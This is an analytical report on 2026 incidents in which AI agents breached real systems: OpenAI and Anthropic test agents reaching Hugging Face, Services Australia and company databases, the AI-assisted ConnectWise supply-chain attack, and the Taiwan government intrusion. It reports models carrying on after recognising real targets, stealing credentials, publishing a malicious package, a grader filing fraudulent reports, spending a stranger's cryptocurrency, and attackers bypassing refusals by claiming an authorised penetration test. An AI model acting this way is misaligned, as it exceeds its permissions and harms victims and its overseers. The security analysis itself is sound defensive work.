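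Albanese said that OpenAI took too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, and the government for the last nine days. The delay mattered because the flaw was still there, and for almost three months anybody who found it could have used it without a password. For the last four weeks before the email, OpenAI knew about the flaw and Services Australia apparently did not. The government has since set up a taskforce and plans an AI safety law for 2027.

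### Anthropic's cases, and OpenAI's total

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic started to check its own tests. It reported that it stopped all its hacking evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next. The earliest incidents dated from April. The models had been through safety training but ran without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic adds to its public versions.

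IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes how differently the models behaved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. It carried on after recognising that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in the hour it was available.
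- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was genuine.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. Two had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Services Australia seems not to have noticed its intruder either. A company has to notice an intrusion before it can contain it, and Hugging Face was unusual in catching the agents itself.

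Both developers later published fuller reports admitting that the incidents had gone further than they first said, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The developers put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that left agents with internet access, and on tasks that were too hard or impossible.

OpenAI has also set up a public page for such incidents. In September, it published six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October, the page listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

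The nineteen entries include more than break-ins. In one, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to file fraudulent reports on its findings. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet to finish a task. OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases "critical". In the first, an agent got round the access controls of an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data, even though it had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In the second, a model that was looking up public data reached live internal systems and changed them. The second case is probably more worrying for an operator, because a change to a live system might disrupt a hospital in a way that downloading old bed counts cannot.

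### How far the Hugging Face breach could have spread

Hugging Face supplies a very large number of developers, some of whom may work for power companies, hospitals or banks. No published account names an operator of critical infrastructure among those affected. The analysis below is therefore mostly inference, based on what the agents held, about what else would have had to be true for an operator to be harmed.

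Suppose Northmere Water buys leak-detection software from a small firm. The firm keeps its prediction model on Hugging Face, and Northmere's office computers download each new version automatically.

#### Stolen access tokens

The agents held two kinds of credential: the 14 users' tokens and the keys they took from Hugging Face's own systems. A token could harm Northmere only if it belonged to the leak-detection firm or someone with similar access, was still valid, and carried permission to change something Northmere uses. Someone would also have to use it for that purpose.

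The investigations confirmed that the tokens worked and that the agents used exposed accounts to create repositories and upload datasets. OpenAI's report does not identify the 14 owners or what else their accounts could change. It gives similarly little detail about the dozens of keys to other companies' services, so outsiders can't tell whether a given key opened only a mailing tool or a system that others depend on.

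Hugging Face blocked this route by revoking the affected credentials, starting a wider replacement of its secrets and advising users to replace their own tokens. When OpenAI contacted it on 20 July about credentials OpenAI had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Permissions also helped in places, for example by blocking a GPT-5.6 agent's attempt to read more of the network's secrets with a server's temporary credentials.

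The agents also created a risk that outsiders would find the credentials they had stolen. They stored credentials in the Organization 1 account, parts of which were open to the public until OpenAI began removing the files around 20 July. They also passed commands and results, including temporary credentials, through a public dataset on Hugging Face. Agents encrypted some of the material, but a criminal who found the rest could have used any credentials that still worked, and not only to get test answers, as the agents wanted to do. OpenAI's report mentions no outsider who used them.

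#### Altered models or software packages

An attacker could reach many more organisations by changing something they all download. In Northmere's case, the agents would have had to alter the leak-detection model, or a package it depends on, and keep the change in place until the next download. The altered file would then have had to run code on Northmere's machine, or at least distort the model's predictions. Even then, the intruder would be on an office computer and would still have to get past any separation between it and the pumps.

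Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and reported that its published packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run) were "verified clean". The second finding is stronger because checking the packages can show that they match what the company meant to publish, while a finding of no evidence depends on how complete the logs are. The agents did create new public datasets to use in the attack, but that is different from altering a model that customers already trusted.

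They came closest on 13 July, when an agent used a stolen key to change one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft pull request, which is a proposal to add a change to the main code. This triggered an automatic process that ran the agent's code and sent a signal out over the network. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a release or the live service. OpenAI's report leaves unclear who closed the pull request. A reviewer may have stopped it, or the agent may have dropped it after showing that its access worked, so we cannot say whether a defence worked or Hugging Face was lucky.

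Other cases show that the method works. Inside OpenAI, the agents replaced a trusted container image with their own, although OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 got its package onto 15 real systems in an hour. In May 2026, criminals posted a fake OpenAI project on Hugging Face that stole passwords from Windows computers. They needed only a convincing name and did not have to break into Hugging Face. The project was downloaded about 244,000 times before it was removed, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), but that isn't a count of victims, since one person or automated system can download a file many times.

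#### Customers' secrets

Customers who run applications on Hugging Face can store passwords and keys there so that the applications can connect to their other systems. The leak-detection firm's application might hold a key to Northmere's flow readings. To use it, an agent would have to reach the place where Hugging Face keeps the key, recognise what it opens and connect from a location that Northmere's systems accept. If the key only allowed reading, the agent could see data but not control anything. To take control, it would need a key that could also send commands, and a careful water company would not give one to a leak-detection firm.

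According to Hugging Face's published findings, the agents read five datasets and records of search queries, but they could have read more. They spent part of the morning of 12 July mapping where the production databases were, and by that afternoon they had passwords for them. The last action investigators recovered came about 22 hours after the agents obtained the passwords. OpenAI describes no bulk reading of customer records in that time.

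This is probably because Hugging Face cut off the agents before they had done much with the passwords, which took a weekend, and because the agents had little reason to read customer records that would not help them pass the test. An extortion gang would have wanted those records and would probably have opened the databases first.

#### Near miss or serious breach?

Some will see these events as a near miss for national systems. The agents had administrator-level access, working passwords and a way to propose changes to a supplier's code. The developer did not know it was responsible until a week after the victim had removed the agents. Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company: "This would be an international crisis." He also compares the intrusion with the Morris Worm of 1988, an experiment that spread out of control and disabled thousands of computers.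 OpenAI expects attackers to use the same method deliberately.

Others will see a serious breach with no demonstrated path to a power station or a hospital. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. More importantly, each of the three routes needed several further conditions, and investigators have not reported finding any operator where all the conditions for a route were met. The "administrator-level" access was also narrower than the term suggests in one part of the network, where agents could list what was there but not change it. Elsewhere, they did start programs with full access to the underlying machine.

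The second reading fits the published evidence better. A near miss implies that something was heading for a national system, and nobody has shown that. The term is fair for Hugging Face's customers, though. If one change had been merged or one database opened, the incident would have been much larger, and the agents' narrow goal helped prevent that.

This assessment could change if it became clear whose services the dozens of stolen keys opened, which Hugging Face and OpenAI may already know. It could also change if it became clear whether any operator runs a model or package from Hugging Face somewhere that affects a live service. Many operators may not know whether they do, because the software could have arrived inside a supplier's product, as it did at Northmere.

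## From one supplier into its customers

Hugging Face has no account inside Northmere Water, so agents that broke into Hugging Face would have needed several more things to go right before they could harm the water company. Other suppliers have direct access to their customers' systems, which the customers agreed to when they signed up. A backup company can read its customers' email, and a managed service provider can log in to their servers. An intruder who takes over a supplier's access doesn't have to break in to each customer separately, and the intruder's activity looks like the supplier's normal work in the customers' logs.

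In October 2026 a group aligned with the Chinese state used AI agents to carry out a supply chain attack on customers of ConnectWise, an American company that makes software for managed service providers, according to Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). Similar attacks from years before AI agents existed help show what the agents added.

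### Three kinds of access that customers approve

When Northmere's manager approved the billing software's application identity, the cloud provider added the software to the list of programs allowed into the company's tenant. The billing supplier holds a credential that proves the program's identity. To get a customer's data, the program presents this credential, names the customer and receives a temporary token for that data. The same credential works for every customer who clicked "accept". No employee logs in, so the provider never sends a code to anyone's phone.

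With remote management software, each of the customer's computers runs a small program that carries out commands from a console at the service provider. A technician can update 500 computers from the console, and an intruder who takes it over can install any other software on them.

Customers' computers download software updates from the supplier and run them, often automatically. To exploit this, an intruder has to slip altered code into the supplier's release, which is usually harder than stealing a credential.

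| Access | What the intruder takes over | What it opens at each customer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application identity | A credential held by the supplier | The cloud data and settings that the program may read or change | Customers who never approved the program are out of reach |
| Remote management | A service provider's console | Commands on every connected machine | Each provider has its own console and its own customers |
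| Software update | The supplier's release process | Code running wherever the product is installed | Customers must install the update, and the intruder must then follow up |

The best-known attack through a software update came in 2020. Russian intelligence officers hid a back door in an update to Orion, a network-monitoring product from the Texan company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The White House later said the intruders had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, roughly 0.6% of those who had installed the update. The intruders had reason to limit their targets because they wanted to stay hidden, but exploiting each one also took skilled people's time. AI agents could remove much of that second limit.

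In July 2021 criminals used flaws in Kaseya's remote management software to spread ransomware. Kaseya said the attack hit about 60 of its direct customers, many of them managed service providers, and up to 1,500 businesses downstream. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed hundreds of shops because its tills stopped working. One of Coop's suppliers used the software, though Coop itself did not buy from Kaseya.

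Attackers still get in through remote management tools. In November 2026, almost 50 organisations were breached through ScreenConnect, ConnectWise's remote management tool, according to *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations* (Greig, 2026). ConnectWise believes the intruders abused a third-party add-on that lets outside programs send commands. It found add-ons from the same family in about 400 service providers' systems, but stressed that having one did not mean an intruder had used it.

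Capstone Technologies Group's *ScreenConnect Attacks Breach MSPs and Impact Dozens of Organizations* reports that attackers reached 286 machines at 47 organisations, all through at least six service providers. (Lojo (2026), in *Huntress Warns of ScreenConnect Attacks Across MSPs*, gives 288 machines.) If there were only six providers, each gave the attackers access to about eight customers on average. ConnectWise warned that technicians could expose their own computers by connecting to an affected machine, in which case the intrusion could spread from a customer back to the provider.

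### What happened at ConnectWise

ConnectWise Cloud Backup, formerly SkyKick, copies a customer's Microsoft 365 data so that the customer can restore it after an accident or an attack. It needs permission to read email, files, chats and the directory (the master list of a customer's accounts and groups) to make the copies, and write permission to restore them. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) points out that whoever holds the program's credential gets these permissions in every tenant that approved the program.

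Microsoft calls the group behind the attack Storm-0940. It has been active since 2021 and usually steals data, according to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026). Before this attack, it had often added its own credentials to application identities in the tenants it entered.

The group began its October campaign by trying to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. It made more than 151,000 attempts from 10 to 14 October, and all of them failed. Lockouts made up nearly 98% of the activity, and 48 of the accounts had more than 1,000 failures each, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*.

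On 15 October the group no longer needed passwords, because it controlled several ConnectWise application identities. Its agents used them to sign in to customers' tenants as the backup service. The security firm Huntress, which protects some of those customers, recorded sign-ins between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, the middle of the night in Tampa, where ConnectWise is based. The intruder moved from one tenant to the next every few seconds.

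It is unclear how the group got ConnectWise's credential. Huntress says that suppliers store this type of credential in their own Microsoft tenant, so no customer could have leaked it. But ConnectWise said it had seen "no successful threat activity" in its own environments, according to *ConnectWise breach* (McCallion, 2026). Both statements could be true if somebody had kept a copy of the credential elsewhere, or if ConnectWise had not detected an intrusion by 20 October.

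In some tenants, after signing in, the agents looked through the directory, changed accounts, groups and administrator roles, and added new credentials to applications. An added credential is a back door that keeps working after ConnectWise has fixed the problem on its side. Microsoft had already seen agents misuse application identities in September. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attacks linked to the extortion group JADEPUFFER in which intruders used such identities to explore cloud systems, collect credentials and delete resources. Deleting a resource that a service depends on could stop the service outright.

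Huntress examined one ConnectWise customer's tenant in detail. At 03:44 UTC on 15 October, a ConnectWise application for managing Microsoft Teams gave itself the highest administrator role. It then added secrets, valid until 2028, to Huntress's security product and to a management tool for service providers, which could give access to that provider's other customers. The sequence took about five minutes.

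That is fast, but a different intruder may have made the changes. They came two and a half hours before the other sign-ins, and the log recorded no address for whoever made them, so Huntress did not link them to those sign-ins. Huntress also found no sign in the log that anybody had opened email or files, but reading the directory through this route leaves no record, so the log can't rule out theft.

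ConnectWise published its first advisory on 16 October and suspended Cloud Backup and two related services the next day. It also revoked the certificates that the affected applications used to sign in, according to Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026). Kovar (2026) reported in *ConnectWise CTO* that the company's chief technology officer called this throwing "the big kill switch" and that Cloud Backup returned on 28 October.

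This shutdown is the clearest loss of service in the case, and ConnectWise chose it to contain the attack. Customers' existing backups remained encrypted and isolated, but at first customers could not open them. A company hit by ransomware that week could not have used them to recover.

Firms that were unaffected still had to confirm it. Robert Cioffi, who co-founded a service provider in New York State, knew only that his firm had "touched SkyKick on a couple of projects", according to *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026). His team spent several hours establishing that neither the firm nor its customers were affected. One customer had a different SkyKick product, which somebody had already disabled. Northmere might have taken much longer, because it had only four IT staff and someone had clicked "accept" three years earlier.

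### Tenants tried and tenants entered

EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) says that the group used ConnectWise's credentials "to attempt sign-ins" at more than 2,250 tenants. This is the most widely reported number, but Microsoft did not say how many customers the group compromised, according to Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026). A later Security Buzz headline, *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026), gives a smaller figure, which probably counts successful sign-ins.

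| Stage | Published count |
|---|---|
| Agents tried to sign in | More than 2,250 tenants (EconoTimes) |
| The credential "reached" the tenant | Nearly 1,000 (Security Buzz) |
| Huntress confirmed a sign-in | 162 by the evening of 16 October, among tenants it could see (IntelFusions) |
| Intruders explored the tenant or changed something | "Multiple" tenants, with no number (Kapko) |
| Intruders stole data | No count |

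Huntress can see only its own customers, so dividing 162 by 2,250 to get 7% doesn't give the success rate. If the Security Buzz figure counts successful sign-ins, the rate was closer to 44%. That still wouldn't be the share of customers who lost data, since Microsoft says a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean anyone read or took anything.

The previous week, the same group had made 151,000 attempts with guessed passwords and got into nothing. It then used a supplier's credential to enter at least 162 tenants, and perhaps nearly 1,000.

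Huntress also saw the intruder try 16 tenants belonging to organisations in policy, national security, trade and critical minerals. Most of them used no ConnectWise products, and the credential gave no access to tenants that had never approved the application. The group seems to have particularly wanted to enter these organisations, and probably tried the credential just in case it worked.

The other famous number, 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, probably describes the password guessing in the days before the ConnectWise sign-ins. Microsoft wrote that the group reached the 2,250 tenants at that rate, but Kapko reports that the earlier failed password guesses also peaked at 2,900 a minute. At that speed, one attempt per tenant would have covered the whole list in 47 seconds. Huntress's observations suggest a slower pace. At one tenant every four seconds, an intruder would get through about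 2,100 tenants in the two hours and 21 minutes that Huntress recorded, close to Microsoft's total. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the agents may have made many attempts at each tenant.

The slower pace is hardly easier for defenders, because an attack can still happen outside working hours. The sign-ins that Huntress recorded were over before 5 am in Tampa. *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that agents can work "around the clock, on weekends, and on holidays".

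### The wider campaign and the sectors it touched

Storm-0940 was also attacking organisations unconnected to ConnectWise. Since September it had used ARTEX, the agentic framework described earlier, against hundreds of organisations worldwide. Two of Microsoft's findings are about this wider campaign, though news reports often present them as findings about ConnectWise.

One is speed. In several attacks the group went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* correctly applies this to "some of the group's attacks". The ConnectWise route may be much faster, judging by the tenant that took five minutes.

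The other is that "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful", according to Microsoft, quoted by Greig. In the same sentence, Microsoft says the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". With hundreds of targets, a failure rate well above half would still leave dozens of victims. Microsoft doesn't say how many attempts succeeded or failed.

It is also unclear which sectors those victims belonged to. Greig writes that the group breached organisations in government, aerospace, defence, finance, manufacturing, technology and energy. Kapko adds chemicals, semiconductors, law firms and others, but describes these organisations as targets. Kapko's wording is safer because it follows Microsoft's statement that the group "used" ARTEX for attacks "targeting hundreds of organizations", and most of those attacks failed.

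The targets fall into roughly seven of the 16 sectors on CISA's list: chemicals, critical manufacturing, the defence industry, energy, financial services, government and information technology. None are in water, health care, communications or transport. That is only mildly reassuring for Northmere, because a list of intended targets leaves out organisations that a group reaches by accident through a shared supplier.

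There seems to be no public breakdown of the ConnectWise customers by sector. The closest substitute is Huntress's description of 16 tenants, and the attempts on them failed. It is fair to say that the group behind the ConnectWise attack went after energy companies and banks, but nobody has shown that it entered any of them through ConnectWise. None of these accounts reports that the group controlled industrial equipment or interrupted an essential service.

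### Agents, scripts and an operator

Microsoft says that AI agents did much of the work, and Huntress says its own records are consistent with that account. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes "scripted tooling, steered by an operator", which doesn't conflict with Microsoft's version. An agent that has to sign in to 2,250 tenants would sensibly write a short script and run it, as a person would, because using a model for each sign-in would be slow and expensive. The customer's log would show a script's requests whether an agent or a person wrote the script.

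The two companies also see different things, because Microsoft runs the service that all the tenants use, while Huntress watches its own customers closely. Microsoft linked the sign-ins to Storm-0940 partly because an internet address that ConnectWise shared on 16 October matched one from the password campaign. The match is decent evidence of who was responsible, but it reveals little about how the work was split between person and machine.

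Records from another ARTEX user give an idea of how such a split can look. The security firm Zscaler examined the workspace of the operator behind the South Korean bank intrusions, according to IntelFusions, and found two months of instructions to AI models. The operator had DeepSeek make a first attempt at each target, then had another Chinese model, GLM, review the work for gaps. A person was managing the models much as one might manage junior staff. (Microsoft does not connect this operator to Storm-0940.)

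The mass sign-in that spread the ConnectWise attack so widely would probably have gone almost as well without AI, since anyone with the stolen credential and a list of tenants could have scripted it in 2020. Agents would help more once the intruders were inside, because every tenant has different accounts, roles and programs, and somebody has to read through them and decide what to change. Agents may be why the attack went as far as it did in some tenants. The SolarWinds intruders followed up on about 109 of 18,000 organisations. A group with agents could follow up on far more of the tenants it enters.

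### A customer with strong defences

Supplier access can also expose a company that takes security seriously. For example, a bank may have a large, round-the-clock security team but keep its salary records and staff messages in another firm's software. An intruder who takes over that firm's access can read them without attacking the bank's own network.

How much further the intruder gets depends on what the bank has connected to the software. If the software can also approve payments, the intruder may gain control of a service that customers rely on. Otherwise, the intruder gets access only to data, such as messages.

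Northmere would want its pumps, like the bank's payments, to be somewhere that its business software could not reach.

### How many operators could one supplier expose?

ConnectWise's customers include many small businesses that could be attacked without causing a national problem. The risk to critical infrastructure depends on how many of a supplier's customers operate it, and how often an attack on one of those operators succeeds. Neither number is public for ConnectWise, so the figures below are assumptions to illustrate the calculation.

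Suppose a supplier has 2,250 customers and 112 of them, about 5%, are operators. An intruder with the supplier's credential tries all of them. Each attempt on an operator has a 2% chance of giving the intruder administrator control of the operator's cloud tenant. At Northmere, that would give the intruder access to email, records and repair schedules, but not to the pumps.

- The average number of operators breached is 112 × 0.02, or about 2.2.
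- The chance that any one operator escapes is 0.98. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 112 escape is 0.98 multiplied by itself 112 times, which is about 0.10.
- So the chance that the intruder breaches at least one operator is about 90%.

An attack that fails 98% of the time at each operator is therefore very likely to succeed at at least one of them. The result depends heavily on the assumed success rate. At 0.5%, the average number of operators breached falls to about 0.6, and the chance of at least one breach falls to 43%. At 44%, the rate at which ConnectWise sign-ins may have worked, the intruder would sign in to about 49 operators, though most of those sign-ins might lead no further.

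The 90% figure also depends on customers being independent of one another, and customers of one supplier are not. They all approved the same program, often with the same permissions, and one service provider may have set up thirty of them with the same mistake. They also share defences. When ConnectWise revoked its certificates, it closed that route into every customer at once, and when Huntress understood what had happened in one tenant, it could warn the others.

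The table keeps the average success rate at 2% and changes only how closely the outcomes are linked.

| How the outcomes are linked | Average breached | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.2 | 90% | Under 0.01% |
| In one attack out of ten, a shared flaw lets each attempt succeed 20% of the time; in the other nine, a shared defence blocks them all | 2.2 | 10% | 10% |
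| The credential works at every operator or at none | 2.2 | 2% | 2% |

The average number of breaches is the same in every row, because linking the outcomes changes when breaches happen but not how many there are in the long run. As the links get stronger, the chance of at least one breach falls, but the chance of a very large breach rises. In the middle case, that chance goes from almost nothing to one in ten, and such an attack would hit about 22 operators on the same day.

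Real attacks are more complicated than any of these rows, but the ConnectWise case looks more like the linked ones. A single credential gave access to many tenants within hours, but only where the customer had approved the application.

Over ten attacks, the independent case and the middle case would each produce about 22 breached operators. In the independent case, about two would be breached at a time, and each would probably find an incident response firm free to help. In the middle case, all 22 would be breached together and would be calling the same few firms at the same time as the supplier's other customers. An intruder with a small human team would have to choose which of the 22 to exploit, but one with enough AI agents might be able to exploit them all at once.

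## From one set of stolen accounts into connected organisations

An intruder can also use accounts and records stolen from one organisation to help them enter another, without abusing any supplier's software. This works because organisations that work together often accept each other's logins and answer each other's requests for data. In July 2026 AI agents used stolen accounts to move through Taiwanese government systems, then turned to the nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies.

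### How one login or record opens another

Suppose Northmere Water shares a regional emergency portal with the hospital group and the three councils. The portal uses single sign-on, so an engineer enters her password once each morning. A central login service checks it and issues a token, a signed message that confirms who she is. Each system on the portal checks the signature and lets her in without another password. Staff no longer need a dozen passwords, but every connected system now relies on the central service's check. An intruder with the engineer's password also gets valid tokens, and the hospital group's system will accept them unless it requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone.

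Passwords can link organisations that have no technical connection. If the engineer uses the same password at Northmere and on a trade association's website, a breach of the website exposes her work account. Predictable passwords can expose many accounts at once. If Northmere built every new employee's password from a staff number, anybody who worked out the rule would have a good guess for each account. The group behind the ConnectWise attack apparently knew of no such rule, and its password guessing failed.

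Some connections are between machines. The health authority might let Northmere's server fetch a nightly list of people on home dialysis, who need a warning before the water goes off. The authority checks that the request comes from Northmere's server but can't tell who is using the server, so an intruder on it could fetch the list too.

Staff records help an intruder decide whom to attack next, though they don't directly give access to any system. They show who looks after the servers, who joined too recently to recognise a manager's voice, and who used to work for the power company. An AI agent can read thousands of these files in the time a person would need to read a few.

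Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs knew about this kind of risk before the July attack. Its review of the threats of 2024, *113年度國家資通安全情勢報告* (2025), has a section on how leaked personal data and credentials defeat protective measures. 台灣大紀元's *AI助駭客偷百萬個資 數發部：慎防精準詐騙* (2026) reports that the ministry warned the public about targeted fraud in November 2026, after breaches at more than ten Taiwanese companies and online platforms affected over a million personal records.

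### Four days in Taiwan's government systems

The public account of the July intrusion comes mainly from Dream, an Israeli security company. On 12 August it described an archive of 1,395 files that the attackers' agents had generated as they worked. Dream did not name the victim, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan, and the ministry confirmed an attack the next day.

The attackers built their framework from two open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. It attacked in 12 waves, running up to eight agents at once, each with its own target or technique, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). Tenable dates the waves to 1–4 July. When the underlying models refused some steps, the attackers told them the work was an authorised penetration test.

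The intrusion went roughly like this:

1. The agents started from a single government web portal. From the code that it sends to every visitor's browser, they worked out how the national login service was organised, and went on to map 21 connected systems.
2. They followed a link to the login service's public manual and downloaded two sample programs. They searched these for faults but found none that they could turn into a working attack.
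3. They found several ways in. Developers had left a testing feature switched on, and it gave a logged-in session to anyone who asked. Another service accepted identity tokens without checking their signatures. On a staff portal, the agents guessed passwords based on employee numbers and solved the picture puzzles meant to keep machines out. This gave them 85 accounts.
4. They tried those accounts on the internal systems behind the shared login. Of the 85, 84 worked, and nothing asked for a second proof of identity.
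5. They copied more than 2,500 personnel records, a full export of a user database, database passwords, and the secrets that programs use to identify themselves to the login service.
6. They began to scan other organisations.

*Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the personnel records came from the justice ministry. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents also left themselves a way back into one government web application.

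The figure of 84 out of 85 is the clearest evidence of how much access a shared login can give. But it is a count of accounts, and nobody has published how many of the 21 mapped systems those accounts could enter or how many agencies owned them. It is also unclear how many accounts the agents tried before they had 85, so we can't work out how common the weak passwords were.

The stolen program secrets may have been more valuable to the attackers than the personnel records. Resetting every employee's password would not have changed these secrets, and anyone who held one might have been able to pose as a trusted program, much as the ConnectWise intruders did with application identities. No published account describes anyone using the stolen secrets this way.

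### Scanned, entered or robbed

Reports differ on how far the agents got beyond the first group of systems. Lagonsin writes that the operation "moved into" connected organisations, including the nuclear safety agency and the energy companies. Tenable says it expanded to "reach" them. Dream's own wording is narrower. *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, published by CyberScoop, quotes the company as saying that the attacker expanded the operation to these organisations, "scanning them all in parallel" for mistakes in their settings, exposed administrator pages and exploitable flaws. Blanchard and Satter also say the nuclear agency was scanned.

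| Target | What the agents did | Outcome shown |
|---|---|---|
| Government staff systems | Logged in with stolen accounts and copied a user database and passwords | Data access |
| One government web application | Left a way back in | Some control of that application |
| Justice ministry | Copied personnel records | Data access |
| Government IT suppliers | Scanned them | None |
| Government email system | Scanned it | None |
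| Nuclear safety agency | Scanned it | None |
| At least seven energy companies | Scanned them | None |

A scan checks systems for possible ways in. The agents may have found some, and the results would be useful to anybody who came back later, but no published account reports a login or a theft at any organisation in the last four rows, or mentions a control system or an interrupted service. The regulator would have been a poor route to a reactor, since it inspects nuclear sites but doesn't run them, and Taiwan had shut its last working reactor in May 2025. The regulator might still hold inspection reports or site plans that would help in planning an attack.

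Scans are also very common in Taiwan. The island's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025, according to Blanchard and Satter, and a total that large must consist mostly of automated probes. On 3 December 2026 the National Institute of Cyber Security said that attackers had been using AI tools to scan and attack agencies and companies indiscriminately since the middle of the year, according to 台灣大紀元's *駭客利用AI發動無差別網攻 資安院籲企業5面向強化防護* (2026). An energy company's security staff might not have investigated one more scan in July.

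It isn't clear that the energy companies were connected to the stolen accounts. Anyone can scan a company's public website without a login, and no report of the attack describes a government login that worked at an energy firm. The spread that Dream documented took place behind one government's shared login, and the step from there to an energy company is only known to have been attempted.

### What the ministry confirmed

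The ministry's statement broadly supports Dream's account. Its monitoring staff detected the attacks in July, and the institute began issuing alerts on 20 July. The attacks clearly came from overseas and combined conventional hacking with agents such as OpenClaw, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The ministry added that the agents used secondary systems, such as backup and test machines, to reach other systems.

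The ministry's statement covers only government agencies and gives no figures, judging by the detailed report in *境外駭客發動AI Agent攻擊政府機關 數發部啟動應變聯防* (謝, 2026). The figures of 21 systems, 85 accounts and 2,564 records come from Dream. The ministry has neither confirmed nor disputed them, although Tenable's summary says it confirmed them.

It said that the affected agencies had finished handling the incident. That probably means they closed the security holes and removed the intruder, but it doesn't mean they stopped the theft. The first alert went out 16 days after the last wave recorded in the archive. Even if the monitoring staff noticed the attack earlier in the month, other agencies got no warning until long after the personnel records were stolen.

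### An archive read by a company that sells defences

Nearly everything else depends on the archive and on Dream's reading of it. Dream sells security to governments and operators, so it gains customers if they believe autonomous attacks have arrived and their current defences won't cope. Amir Becker, its chief strategy officer, used the announcement to say governments "simply aren't ready". Dream declined to share the data with Reuters, and no other company had published an analysis of the archive by the time Tenable wrote its assessment.

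That is no reason to dismiss the findings. The ministry had reason to deny a break-in that had not happened, but it confirmed an attack in the same month with one of the same tools. Dream also says it notified the affected agencies through national emergency response teams, so the agencies could have checked its claims against their own logs.

The archive also calls for some caution because agents wrote much of it, and agents can be wrong about what they have achieved. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude had reported passwords that did not work. The Taiwan framework had separate agents recheck each finding, and they rejected seven, including a supposed database flaw that was actually a slow email server. These checks are somewhat reassuring, but one model checking another may share its mistakes. Copies of real personnel records would be much stronger evidence than an agent's note that it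 had stolen some.

Several similar cases were discovered because the attackers were careless. Trend Micro used leaked conversations to trace an intruder who compromised six Mexican government bodies with an AI agent's help between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* describes exposed folders that the security firm Hunt.io found from an operation against the ministry. The attackers ran Hermes only days after the Taiwan attack and also used stolen credentials. Attackers who protect their files are harder to study and may also be better at breaking in. If so, the known cases understate what skilled attackers can do with these frameworks.

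The Mexican case also makes it doubtful that the Taiwan intrusion was the first of its kind. SecureWorld calls it the first fully autonomous attack on a government, but Dream calls it "near-autonomous" and writes that a system like this takes careful adjustment and "more work than 'just' running a model". Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Reuters that a capable person had still chosen the victim and set the objective. The ministry's description of a mixture of manual hacking and agents seems the safest, although it doesn't specify how much of the work each did.

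### Who was behind it

Nobody has established who was responsible, though suspicion falls on China. The framework's internal status reports were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while its analysis of the targets was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. Dream concluded only that the operator was a Chinese speaker, and the ministry did not name a country.

Tenable favoured a contractor close to the Chinese state or a patriotic volunteer as the explanation, with direct state sponsorship a close second. It also considered a false flag, in which somebody else plants misleading clues. Language is weak evidence against a false flag when agents write the notes, because an operator anywhere could tell them to write in Simplified Chinese. Tenable points out that the choice of targets fits Chinese intelligence priorities. This seems to be better evidence than the language,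 although anyone imitating a Chinese operation would probably pick similar targets.

### What the agents added

Nobody has confirmed that the attack used a previously unknown flaw in any product. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, quoted in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, said the agents "invented nothing new". The agencies could have closed every known route with ordinary maintenance, such as turning off old test features and changing weak passwords.

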